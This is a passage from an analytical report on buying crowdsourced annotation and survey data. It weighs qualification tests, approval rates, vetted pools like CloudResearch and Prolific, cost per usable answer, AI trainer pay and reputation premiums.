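Workers already trade advice about entry requirements on Reddit and their own forums, and test answers could spread there too. A buyer can make copying harder by drawing ten questions at random from a bank of 100. Even then, a worker who is normally 60 percent accurate but has seen the answers to half the bank will get about 80 percent of the questions right. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, the worker's chance of passing rises from 17 percent to 68 percent. Writing new questions solves this problem for a while but doesn't stop workers from using AI to answer them.

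The official answers can also be wrong, or at least debatable. In one sentence from the disease project, 13 of 15 workers highlighted "febrile convulsions". The answer key counted this as an error, although it accepted "benign familial infantile convulsions" elsewhere. A test question based on that sentence would have penalised the 13 and rewarded the two who missed the phrase.

When a task depends on preference, a test can select people who share its author's preferences. Suppose 60 percent of users like brief chatbot answers, 40 percent like friendlier ones, and the test's author likes brief ones. If the first group matches the author's answers 85 percent of the time and the second group 60 percent, a pass mark of eight out of ten turns the 60/40 split into 88/12 among those who pass. The pass rates are the same as in the earlier example, because a test score doesn't show whether a worker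 is bad at the task or disagrees with the author.

Something like this may have contributed to the high agreement among Zhang and colleagues' workers, who had qualified by matching the authors' ratings. Three researchers with no connection to the paper also did the endurance stage, and they agreed with each other less than the workers did. Kummerfeld warns that selecting workers through a first task may also bias the sample on subjective questions, and suggests weighting the responses to make them more representative if the sample is large enough. Weighting works only if the buyer knows which characteristics to weight by, and the buyer is unlikely to have a record of which workers prefer brief answers.

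### After the pass

A pass shows what someone using the account could do on one occasion, when they had a good reason to try. It is much weaker evidence of how hard they will work afterwards. One of the 12 workers on Zhang and colleagues' list had passed the attention check and made only one mistake on the test. In the endurance stage, this worker submitted most batches in less time than people usually need just to read the articles, but only had to finish the stage to get onto the list. Leaving that worker out raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

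Quality held up better in the disease project, where Good and colleagues blocked only one of 145 workers for repeated poor results. However, about a tenth of the abstracts had known answers, and workers saw their scores on these immediately. These continuing checks may have done more than the test to maintain quality.

A buyer can also require workers to retake the test periodically. Repeating a $5 test every 500 labels adds only a cent to each label, and it could catch a worker whose skill has slipped or an unskilled new user of the account. But it won't catch someone who works carefully only during tests or uses a capable AI to take them.

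## What an approval rate measures

An approval rate covers everything an account has ever submitted, whereas a qualification test shows how well someone worked on one occasion. On Mechanical Turk, buyers could approve a finished task, which released the pay, or reject it, which withheld the pay and counted against the worker. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a technical guide for buyers, defines the rate as the percentage of a worker's submissions that buyers approved, stored as a whole number. Buyers could not look up a worker's rate, but they could set a minimum, usually 95 or 98 percent, and the platform kept out everyone below it.

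Most research on approval rates comes from Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Other platforms still use approval rates. On Connect, CloudResearch's marketplace, a participant with five rejections in 500 projects has a rate of 99 percent. Buyers can filter participants by this rate, although CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings* notes that participants cannot see it. Acceptance rates are also one factor in how Prolific's algorithm chooses which participants see a study, according to its *Submissions guide*.

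### How the number moves

Amazon gave every worker with fewer than 100 submissions an approval rate of 100 percent, because a single early rejection would otherwise have lowered a newcomer's rate by several points. New accounts therefore passed any percentage cut-off, and buyers who wanted to exclude them had to add a second condition, typically at least 100 approved tasks.

Even 100 tasks are too few to estimate a worker's approval rate reliably. If buyers reject 3 percent of a worker's submissions in the long run, the worker still has a 42 percent chance of showing an approval rate of 98 percent or higher after 100 submissions. After 1,000 submissions, the chance is about 3 percent.

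An approval rate based on a long record is more reliable but changes more slowly. A worker with 1,000 approvals and no rejections can then have 20 rejections in a row and still have a rate just above 98 percent. The table shows how many rejections a worker with no earlier rejections can receive before losing access.

| Approved tasks so far | 95% cut-off | 98% cut-off | 99% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
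| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 20 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 526 | 204 | 101 |

A worker who stops trying, or a stranger who takes over the account, can therefore live off the old record for some time.

An approval rate is the share of submissions that buyers did not reject in time, including those they never reviewed. Amazon's standard policy approved any submission that the buyer had not reviewed within 30 days, and Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* gives buyers 21 days.

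### When a good record was enough

Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) tested whether buyers of survey responses needed any safeguard beyond the approval rate. In their first experiment, they gave a personality survey to 458 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 95 percent and 236 with rates below that. About 70 percent of each group also got attention checks, including a question about whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. At least one check was failed by 2.6 percent of the workers with high approval rates and 33.9 percent of those with lower rates.

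High-reputation workers also answered related questions more consistently. On a scale measuring how much people enjoy thinking, their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for low-reputation workers. Attention checks made no difference to the quality of data from high-reputation workers, but helped somewhat with low-reputation workers by identifying the careless ones.

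Experienced workers might have recognised the checks, so the researchers wrote new ones for a second experiment. They planned to compare workers above 95 percent with workers below 90 percent, and people who had done more than 500 tasks with people who had done fewer than 100. They collected 537 responses from high-reputation workers in less than two days, but only 30 from the low-reputation group in ten days, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to $1. They dropped that comparison and looked only at experience. About 80 percent of the experienced workers passed all the new checks, compared with 71 percent of the less experienced ones. The researchers concluded that a high approval rate was sufficient for good data and that attention checks were unnecessary.

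The first experiment is good evidence for that conclusion, at least for surveys in which the main danger was people not reading. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could not test reputation. About a quarter of the high-reputation workers who got the new checks failed at least one, roughly nine times the failure rate on the familiar checks. Some of the near-perfect performance in the first experiment may have come from workers who had seen the questions before, although the new checks may also have been harder.

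Low-reputation workers were scarce either because rejections had driven careless workers off the platform or because buyers were approving too much work. Peer and colleagues thought the first explanation more likely, but later evidence favours the second. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025), 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Connect responded to 27 pairs of items with opposite meanings, which an attentive person should answer in opposite ways. Restricting the Mechanical Turk sample to workers with long records and high approval rates did not fix its poor data. Zhang and colleagues' screening also found many inattentive workers with near-perfect records.

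### Why buyers approve poor work

Almost 90 percent of researchers who use CloudResearch reject less than 1 percent of submissions, and only 4 percent ever reject more than 5 percent, according to company data that Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig published. CloudResearch sells its own screening, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but that does not easily explain rejection rates this low. If a tenth of submissions are poor and buyers reject 1 percent of all submissions, they catch at most one poor submission in ten. At that rate, a worker who is careless a fifth of the time will average a 98 percent approval rate, and one who is careless half the time will average 95 percent.

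Rejecting work is unpleasant for the buyer. For *Tragedy of the Commons*, Xia (2022) interviewed 15 scholars who used crowd workers and 17 university ethics-board staff. One scholar had proof that some workers had never used the software the task required. The researchers first refused to pay them, but did not want a fight and gave in when the workers complained. An ethics-board director estimated that three quarters of workers' complaints about rejections were aggressive.

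Ethics rules also discourage rejections. Some review boards expect researchers to pay everyone who takes part, and on Mechanical Turk a buyer could not pay for a submission and also mark it as bad. The University of Pittsburgh allows rejections but warns that they can harm workers' ratings and asks researchers to state the grounds in advance. Prolific tells buyers to keep rejections to a minimum. In some cases, such as when a participant fails a fair comprehension check twice, it suggests asking the participant to return the submission, which brings neither pay nor the penalty for a rejection.

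Each of these choices is reasonable for the buyer who makes it, but together they make the record less useful to everyone. One of Xia's interviewees called this a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each looks only to their own interest. Suppose a rejection saves the buyer a 50-cent payment but leads to a dispute that takes $5 worth of the buyer's time. It takes 21 rejections to push a worker with 1,000 approvals below 98 percent. If that would save future buyers $200 in wasted spending, each rejection is worth about $9.50 to them. Buyers as a group would gain about $5 from each rejection, but the buyer who issues it would lose $4.50.

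Buyers who won't reject poor work can still avoid the workers who submit it. In *How to Create a Universal Exclude Worker List*, Robinson recommends listing workers whose work is not good enough for research but does not deserve a rejection, and excluding them from the buyer's future studies. This protects one laboratory, but other laboratories won't know about these workers unless somebody pools the lists, as CloudResearch does for its screened group.

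### Everyone near the top

Because approval is lenient, most scores are close to 100 percent. In Peer and colleagues' second experiment, experienced workers reported an average approval rate of 99.4 percent and less experienced workers 99.2 percent. A 95 percent cut-off can do little to separate workers like these.

Matherly's *A panel for lemons?* (2019) examined this positivity bias, the tendency to judge work more favourably than it deserves, in five studies with 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers. Because of the bias, workers' reputations were almost indistinguishable, except for scores at the very top of the scale and status markers. Matherly therefore advised buyers to require a 99 percent approval rate instead of 95 percent. The tasks were mostly subjective, which may have hidden some differences in quality, and the workers had all chosen to do research studies.

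Kummerfeld found similar results with more objective tasks. In the experiment on marking mentions in a document, fewer than a quarter of the workers in any group with an approval rate below 99 percent reached the standard for good work. In a follow-up restricted to workers at 99 percent or above with at least 1,000 approvals, 60 out of 92 did. The groups in the main experiment had only 12 to 15 people each, but a separate task, rating the sentiment of short texts, showed the same drop below 99 percent.

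A 99 percent cut-off therefore screens workers better than a 95 percent one, though about a third of those 92 workers still fell short. It also leaves buyers little room to raise the cut-off if scores keep rising, since Amazon's whole-number scale had only one step above 99.

### Faults that nobody noticed

Even a strict buyer can reject work only for the faults they find. If a worker with no medical training prefers the friendlier answer about ibuprofen and warfarin, a buyer who knows no pharmacology will probably approve the worker's choice. Buyers also routinely approved the AI-assisted submissions that Guntuku identified, and groups of workers who all meet a 98 percent approval requirement can differ in how much they use AI.

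Buyers can be poor judges even of work they examine. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016), in *Boomerang*, asked experienced buyers to accept or reject titles that workers had written to summarise search queries. Buyers working under ordinary conditions agreed with the researchers' careful labels only 66 percent of the time. The whole experiment had only 12 buyers, so that figure is rough.

The rate also combines every kind of task. A thousand approvals for tagging photographs count the same as a thousand for comparing medical answers, so a buyer looking for a pharmacist learns little from the rate. At best, a high rate suggests that the worker follows instructions and rarely submits obviously bad work.

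### First records and fresh names

A worker whose record is ruined may be able to open a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed how cooperation is affected when people can easily change names. If a cheat can freely return as a newcomer, a bad record is never worse than no record. The community can then discourage cheating only by treating newcomers worse than people with good records, so that people lose something by abandoning a good name. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement could sustain significantly more cooperation.

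Under Amazon's rule for new accounts, a worker banned for cheating who managed to register again would have an approval rate of 100 percent, which is the fresh start that the theory warns about. The minimum number of approved tasks served as the dues. Kummerfeld cites research in which tasks with such a minimum paid a median of $4.14 an hour, well above the platform's overall median, and about 80 percent of the tasks open to new workers paid less than 10 cents. One forum advised newcomers to spend their first 1,000 tasks collecting approvals and to worry about money later.

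Workers who follow that advice will choose easy tasks from lenient buyers, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would do harder work. Unlike most buyers, one of Xia's scholars recruited people with almost no record, expecting them to try harder and not to recognise the usual checks. Some ethics-board staff objected that such workers might try too hard to please. Platforms can also check identities to make new names harder to get, which reduces the disadvantage that honest newcomers have to accept.

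### Ratings that return to the rater

Boomerang, the reputation system that Gaikwad and colleagues designed, tries to solve the commons problem by giving each buyer a personal reason to rate honestly. After a task, the buyer rates workers as below, at or above expectations. When the same buyer posts another task, the workers that buyer rated above expectations see it first. If their uptake slows, the system opens the task to the middle group, and finally to the lowest. A buyer who overrates a poor worker will therefore get more of that worker's output. For workers the buyer has never rated, the system uses their average rating from other buyers, so honest private ratings also improve the shared record.

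In the main test, 35 buyers rated workers on three tasks, some with an ordinary rating form and some with Boomerang. Each buyer then made ten private choices about which of three workers was best. Ordinary ratings predicted an average of 3.9 of the ten choices and Boomerang ratings 4.6. Random guessing would get 3.3, so the ordinary ratings contained very little information, and Boomerang's advantage over chance was roughly twice as large. Buyers gave the top rating an average of 15.2 times out of 21 with the ordinary form and 8.7 times with Boomerang.

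Boomerang also has workers rate buyers, and it puts tasks from the buyers a worker rates highly at the top of that worker's list. In a test with 42 workers, Boomerang ratings predicted 5.6 out of ten private choices between buyers, compared with 4.5 for ratings made without it.

A second feature shows workers how often each buyer rejects people with ratings like theirs. A buyer will attract careless workers by never rejecting anyone and drive good workers away by rejecting good work. When buyers knew that workers would see these figures, their decisions to accept or reject matched the researchers' labels 78 percent of the time, up from 66 percent. Workers responded to the figures in another test, where 40 workers completed 180 tasks, 75 percent of them for buyers with rejection rates of 3 percent or less. But the researchers had assigned the rates at random, so the test doesn't show whether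 good workers would stay with a buyer who rejects only bad work. If they avoided that buyer too, publishing the rates would give buyers even more reason to be lenient.

The experiments were short, and participants had no lasting stake in the platform. Gaikwad and colleagues argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it would be among regular users, though the novelty of the system could have made it look larger. The incentive also depends on repeat business, so a developer who buys comparisons every week has good reason to rate carefully, while a student running one survey has almost none.

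Xia mentions another design, by Whiting and colleagues, in which workers review each other's work. Reviewers who do the same kind of task may notice faults that a buyer would miss, though they might also judge each other leniently.

### Rejection without appeal

Harsher rating would make approval rates more informative, but buyers' mistakes would do more damage. Gaikwad and colleagues note that buyers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay, and workers had no way to contest the decision. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) lists problems that workers brought to Turkopticon, the worker-run group for which Kauffman organised, including mass rejections, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on people who shared an internet address with a relative.

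One mass rejection can ruin a good record. If a buyer rejects 200 submissions from a worker with 1,000 approvals, the worker's approval rate falls to 83 percent. Getting back to 98 percent takes another 8,800 approvals with no further rejections. At Kummerfeld's estimate of about 140 seconds a task, that is some 340 hours of work, most of it for buyers who don't require a good record. Kummerfeld worries that evidence for a 99 percent cut-off will leave workers even more exposed to mass rejections.

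In a petition to Amazon, *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, workers acknowledged that bad workers exist and asked for a limit on how many rejections could affect a worker's rate when a buyer rejected everything, such as ten a day. With that limit, the worker in the example would have kept a 99 percent rate. The platform would need to distinguish a buyer who rejects everyone from one who rejects a single worker's whole batch. Otherwise, someone who submitted 200 random answers in a day would get the same protection.

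Buyers can reduce the harm without approving everything. Edelman and colleagues recommend stating the criteria in advance, looking for several signs of carelessness instead of relying on one failed check, and letting workers redo the task where possible. They point out that pass rates on some attention checks vary with education and race, so a buyer who rejects people over a single question may be penalising something other than carelessness.

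Separating ratings from pay would help more. Boomerang lets a buyer pay for a disappointing answer and still give it a low rating. The worker then loses early access to that buyer's tasks but keeps the money already earned. Low ratings can still hurt the worker by lowering the average that other buyers rely on. Boomerang therefore gives recent ratings more weight, so a worker can recover from a bad week without completing thousands of extra tasks.

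## Vetted pools and what they cost per usable answer

A platform can assess workers itself, rather than rely on buyers to reject bad work, and offer buyers only a vetted pool. Answers from a vetted pool usually cost more than answers from an open marketplace, but buyers discard fewer of them. The fair comparison is therefore the cost per usable answer, which is the buyer's total spending on pay, fees, screening and review divided by the number of answers good enough to keep.

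### How CloudResearch sorted 165,000 workers

CloudResearch sold the MTurk Toolkit, a set of tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk, so it could follow the same workers across thousands of studies. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company vetted them. The company looked for workers whom several researchers had separately put on their exclusion lists. It gave workers its own surveys, drawing questions from a large library so that people did not keep seeing the same checks. It also looked for technical signs of cheating, such as internet traffic from suspicious locations or software that fills in grids of questions. From 2020 it assessed about 165,000 workers, admitted about 100,000 to its Approved Group and blocked the other 65,000.

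Hauser and colleagues tested the result by giving the same 12-minute survey to about 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and 300 workers from an open sample. Workers in the open sample had to meet the usual requirements of 100 completed tasks and a 95 percent approval rate.

| Measure | Approved | Open | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions correct, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
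| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Common-sense questions correct, out of 3 | 2.65 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Consistency of answers about extraversion (alpha) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Would pay more than $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers when told not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |
| Left the survey window during those questions | 18.3% | 28.9% | 33.2% |
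| Gap between two versions of the trolley dilemma | 62 points | 43 points | 21 points |

Approved workers also did best at describing simple pictures. The groups did about equally well when asked for the population of Chicago, with 5 to 9 percent of each giving an implausible figure.

On most rows of the table, the open sample scored almost exactly the same as an even mix of approved and blocked workers would. The 95 percent approval requirement apparently did little to keep out workers CloudResearch would have blocked.

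The trolley dilemma was one of four classic experiments in the survey. People are usually more willing to sacrifice one life to save five by pulling a lever than by pushing a bystander in front of a trolley. This difference was much smaller in the open sample than in the Approved Group. The number of people needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size, so a researcher would need about twice as many people from the open sample. The blocked workers showed a weak trolley effect and no detectable effect in the other three experiments. But in one of those three, which asked people to estimate a product quickly, the open sample did about as well as the approved workers.

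All of the paper's six authors except Hauser worked for CloudResearch. The team registered its plan in advance and published the data. The validation is partly circular, because CloudResearch had sorted workers using attention and consistency measures much like those in the survey. The classic experiments are better evidence, because CloudResearch had not admitted or blocked workers based on their views on the trolley problem. None of the questions tested specialist knowledge, so this kind of vetting can identify careful readers but not specialists such as pharmacists. The study also predates ChatGPT, and current chatbots can easily answer the common-sense questions that the researchers chose because they were hard for computers.

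Hauser and colleagues also recruited a sample of workers who had each completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 99 percent approval rate, but did not analyse it separately. Fewer than 3,500 people on Mechanical Turk met those requirements, and CloudResearch had already vetted more than 95 percent of the sample. CloudResearch's Approved Group had tens of thousands of active workers, so it gave buyers a far larger pool than those requirements did.

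### A cheap response can be an expensive answer

*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) reports the cost per usable answer on four paid platforms. The researchers bought about 500 responses to the same eight-minute survey from each platform and took no funding from any of them. Participants on Prolific, CloudResearch and Mechanical Turk received 96 cents each and needed 100 previous surveys and a 95 percent approval rate. On CloudResearch, the researchers also used the Approved Group and several location filters. Qualtrics, which buys responses from other suppliers, set its own pay and had no approval-rate filter.

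Douglas and colleagues counted a respondent as high-quality only if they failed no more than one of five attention checks and took at least three minutes. The respondent also had to leave the comment box blank or write something meaningful in it, confirm that their own data were good, and have a worker ID, IP address and location that no other respondent had.

| Platform | Cost per response | High-quality share | Cost per high-quality respondent | Cost per person who recalled a video |
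|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $1.29 | 67.9% | $1.90 | $1.55 |
| CloudResearch | $1.24 | 62.0% | $2.00 | $1.51 |
| Mechanical Turk | $1.15 | 26.4% | $4.36 | $2.20 |
| Qualtrics | $4.35 | 53.2% | $8.17 | $5.80 |

Mechanical Turk was the cheapest platform per response but cost more than twice as much as Prolific or CloudResearch per high-quality respondent. CloudResearch could have charged up to $2.70 per response, more than double its actual price, before Mechanical Turk became the better deal.

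The cost gap depends on the definition of quality. Almost half of the Mechanical Turk respondents shared a location with someone else, which may mean that one person used several accounts or only that two people lived in the same town. The data quality question also penalises people who admit they were distracted. The last column of the table instead measures whether people could later pick the correct description of a 75-second video from three options, which is not part of the definition. By that measure, Mechanical Turk cost a little over 40 percent more than the two vetted pools. This test is still lenient, since someone guessing would be right a third of the time.

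These figures leave out the researcher's time, which makes weak pools look cheaper than they are. If a response costs c, reviewing it costs r and a share s of responses is usable, each usable response costs (c + r)/s. Suppose a research assistant takes three minutes to check each response, which costs $1. A usable response then costs $8.14 on Mechanical Turk and $3.61 on CloudResearch. The difference almost doubles, from $2.36 to $4.53, because the buyer also pays to review the bad responses.

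### Who paid for the comparison

Much of the research comparing these platforms comes from people with a stake in the result. Douglas and colleagues report that researchers connected with Prolific, including its chief executive, published a study that rated Prolific's data best. CloudResearch replied that the researchers had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters, and the Prolific team then added a second study with the filters on.

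A more recent comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also has ties to Prolific. It recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions across 10 platforms, and flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from AI agents, compared with 1 percent or fewer everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of modern AI. However, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6 to 41 percent of participants failed its own tests.

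Differences between human respondents mattered several times more for data quality than agents or chatbot use did. Direct panels, which recruit their own members, had better data on nearly all measures than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces that combine respondents from many suppliers. Direct panels charged more per response but cost the least per response that met the researchers' quality thresholds.

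Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the tool the study used to detect agents. Gordon and one other author work for the company, and a third used to advise it. Prolific runs a direct panel, so the study favoured its funder's type of business. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, objected that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the detector. The study also recruited only people with high approval ratings, so its results may not apply to a completely open pool.

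The choice of detector affects the cost comparison less than it affects the estimated number of agents. If a buyer on Mechanical Turk discarded 16 percent of responses, the price of each remaining response would rise by 19 percent. In Douglas and colleagues' data, discarding low-quality respondents nearly quadrupled that price. Their study is older and covers fewer platforms, but no platform funded it, and it supports the finding that vetted panels are cheaper per usable answer.

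In Bradley's open letter, Prolific also promises to refund buyers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. This resembles the guarantees that Akerlof expected in markets with hidden quality, because it would cost more for a platform with more detected agents. Refunds would equal 2 percent of buyers' spending if 1 percent of responses triggered them, and 32 percent if 16 percent did. But the guarantee does not cover careless humans, who were the larger problem in Gordon and colleagues' results.

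### What AI developers pay

Douglas and colleagues' participants earned the equivalent of $7.20 an hour, but people who train AI systems can earn much more. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks advertisements across the industry, put the median advertised rate in early December 2026 at $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150. At the top of the market, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Most workers may earn less than the advertised rates. Mercor's rates for tagging videos, for example, were $16 and $21.

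Even generalist jobs may require good credentials. Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour. Applicants must either be studying for or have recently finished a master's degree, or have two to three years' experience and a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution". They then have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and take a paid assessment. *Geophysics Expert*, on AITraining.jobs, lists a Mercor job for a mineral exploration geophysicist at $80 to $90 an hour.

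Developers pay more than these hourly rates because the vendor takes a share. If Mercor's average markup of about 50 percent on pay applied to both jobs, a developer would pay about $83 for an hour of the generalist's time and $128 for the geophysicist's. Platform fees were lower in Douglas and colleagues' study, at 20 percent on Mechanical Turk and 30 percent on Prolific, but the researchers wrote the tasks and checked the results themselves.

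For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the break-even ratio gives a rough idea of how much more accurate an expert must be. If the generalist is 70 percent accurate and the experts take the same time, the geophysicist is worth the extra money at about 74 percent accuracy and a $400 lawyer at about 92 percent.

### Expertise or screening

Douglas and colleagues' comparison of Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch gives the clearest price for screening. Both used the same workforce and paid participants the same amount, so the extra 9 cents per response on CloudResearch paid for the filters and related services. For about 8 percent more money, the researchers more than doubled the share of high-quality respondents. However, the 9 cents is what CloudResearch charged, and vetting each worker could have cost the company more or less than that.

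The $30 gap between Mercor's generalist and geophysicist looks more like a payment for expertise, because it is a difference in workers' pay and the same company screens both. Few people can interpret magnetic surveys of ore deposits, and those who can have other well-paid work. If Mercor's average markup applies, the developer pays about $45 more for the geophysicist. The extra $15 goes to Mercor and could reflect a longer search for geophysicists, more expensive review or a percentage markup on higher pay.

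Public data don't break down the vendor's share. Suppose a vendor spends $300 to find and vet each worker. If the worker then does 15 hours a week for ten weeks, screening adds $2 to the cost of each hour. If the project ends after two eight-hour days, it adds nearly $19. Short projects are a risk. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about the same Katya who worked for Mercor, reports that her first project was paused two days after she started and then cancelled. A vendor can recover some of the screening cost by moving workers to new projects, as Mercor did with her, but outsiders don't know how often that happens.

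Comparing different companies is even harder. On December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. In law, medicine and finance the gap was 12.5 times, with a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These figures cover jobs open to US residents, so the gap isn't simply a difference between American and foreign wages. But the law, medicine and finance category could include a surgeon at one company and a bookkeeper at another. The gap could reflect expertise, stricter screening, harder work or different bargaining power, and we can't tell from advertised rates alone how much each contributes.

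### What the price leaves out

A vetted pool takes time to build but can be quick to use. Katya waited several weeks between her interview with Mercor's AI and her first job offer. For her next job, the Zoom induction came 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. Researchers with more time than money can use a student pool, which cost Douglas and colleagues nothing. About 53 percent of the students met their standard, but recruitment took a 14-week semester, compared with days on the paid platforms.

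Members of a vetted pool may also do many tasks. CloudResearch participants in the same study reported taking a median of 800 surveys in the past year, compared with 170 on Prolific and 130 on Mechanical Turk, although the averages for CloudResearch and Mechanical Turk were much closer. Hauser and colleagues argue that overuse is no worse in the Approved Group than elsewhere, because thousands of new accounts join each month and researchers can exclude the most experienced workers. Douglas and colleagues found no sign that experience by itself made answers worse. Experience can still matter if people recognise a standard experiment. Frequent surveys can also tire people, so the survey company Verasight (2026) limits how many each member can take.

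For annotation, the greater risk is that a few people's tastes determine the result. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer brief chatbot answers, and each worker consistently prefers either brief or friendly ones. With 20 randomly chosen workers, the estimated share who prefer brief answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points, however many comparisons each worker makes. With 200 workers, it falls to 3.5 points.

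Screening can also change who is in the pool. People who identified as Hispanic made up 10.3 percent of the Approved Group and 15.2 percent of the wider Mechanical Turk population, and Black workers made up 9.1 and 11.8 percent. Hauser and colleagues considered the two populations a close match overall. Some of the difference may come from removing people who had lied about their identity or location, but the vetting may also have excluded some honest workers.

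Older people are particularly hard to find. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2021, when the team asked CloudResearch's approved pool for 40 people aged 71 or over. They could not fill the quota, so they lowered the minimum age to 65 for the last 15 places. The final sample had two people aged 80 or over, while each of three broader survey panels supplied between 28 and 35.

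*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro and colleagues) found a similar trade-off among 13,053 people. Samples with demographic quotas were closer to the general population, but their members often answered less carefully. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, people in every sample reacted differently to the words "welfare" and "poor", but the reaction varied by party, race and age only in the more representative samples. Reweighting the other samples did not recover those differences. A developer who wants to know whether groups of users disagree about a chatbot's answers could therefore get careful responses from a vetted pool and still miss the disagreement.

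Buyers also come to depend on whoever runs the pool. Kauffman wrote on September 1, 2026, that news of Mechanical Turk's closure had broken the previous week, which gave buyers about five weeks to prepare. Robinson's *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit* had already announced that CloudResearch would retire its Toolkit by the end of the year. The Toolkit stopped running studies on September 30, the day the marketplace closed, according to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reported that some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk for data work and had to find alternatives. William & Mary's *Amazon MTurk Closure* told university researchers to amend any ethics protocol that named the platform. A buyer's private list of good workers also lost much of its value if it contained only their Mechanical Turk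 IDs.

An open marketplace also limits what vetted pools can charge. In Douglas and colleagues' data, buyers would have had reason to leave CloudResearch if its price had risen above $2.70 per response. With Mechanical Turk gone, that limit depends on other platforms, or on buyers doing their own screening with the two-stage recruitment that Celebi and colleagues recommend.

### When an open pool is the better buy

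The cost per usable answer is the price per answer divided by the share of answers that are usable. CloudResearch's vetted pool cost about 8 percent more than Mechanical Turk's open pool, so Mechanical Turk cost less per usable answer if its usable share was at least 93 percent of CloudResearch's.

Very easy work can meet that condition. In Douglas and colleagues' survey, one attention check was to multiply 3 by 4, and 98.4 percent of Mechanical Turk respondents got it right. If that had been the whole task, a correct answer would have cost $1.17 on Mechanical Turk, $1.25 on CloudResearch and $1.30 on Prolific. An open pool also makes sense when software can check answers for almost nothing and the buyer pays only for correct ones.

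A broad sample with quotas can be better when the buyer wants to know what different kinds of people think. The buyer can accept a higher cost per usable answer to hear from people who are rare in the vetted pool. Stagnaro and colleagues found that two attention checks early in a survey made responses more reliable without making the sample less representative.

A small trial is often enough to choose between two pools. If their shares of usable answers are as far apart as 26 and 62 percent, 100 answers from each pool will almost certainly reveal the difference. If the shares are 85 and 90 percent, about 700 answers from each are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. On a job of a few thousand answers, a trial that large could cost more than choosing the wrong pool.

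## The pay premium needed to keep a trusted worker honest

Once a worker has joined a vetted pool, the buyer can worry less about skill and more about effort. The worker can still save time by skimming or pasting in a chatbot's answer, and the main risk is losing the account. The more the account is worth to the worker, the more this risk deters cheating. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) quotes Adam Smith's 1776 remark that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. Such extra pay is a quality-assuring premium if it makes keeping the position worth more than cheating.

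### Why a good name has to pay

Klein and Leffler analyse a firm whose customers cannot check quality before they buy. The firm can deliver the quality it promised, or it can cheat for one period by selling something cheaper to make at the same price, after which nobody buys from it again. In an ordinary competitive market the price just covers the firm's costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave and will cheat even though everyone finds out. The firm stays honest only if its price exceeds its costs by enough that the future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

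Customers who understand this will not believe a promise of high quality at a lower price, and anyone trying to bargain rates down should be worried by that. If one of Mercor's video taggers needed $12 an hour to make up for the effort and for forgoing the next best job, the pay cut from $21 to $16 reduced the premium from $9 to $4, leaving the worker with less than half as much reason to protect the position.

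*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) shows that, in the simplest case, the premium must equal the interest rate per period multiplied by what the seller would save by cutting quality to the minimum. The 1980 working paper shows that infrequent sales, slow detection and quality that is hard to judge all have the same effect as a higher interest rate. New sellers have to start at the price of the lowest quality, so the premium also repays what they lose while building a reputation.

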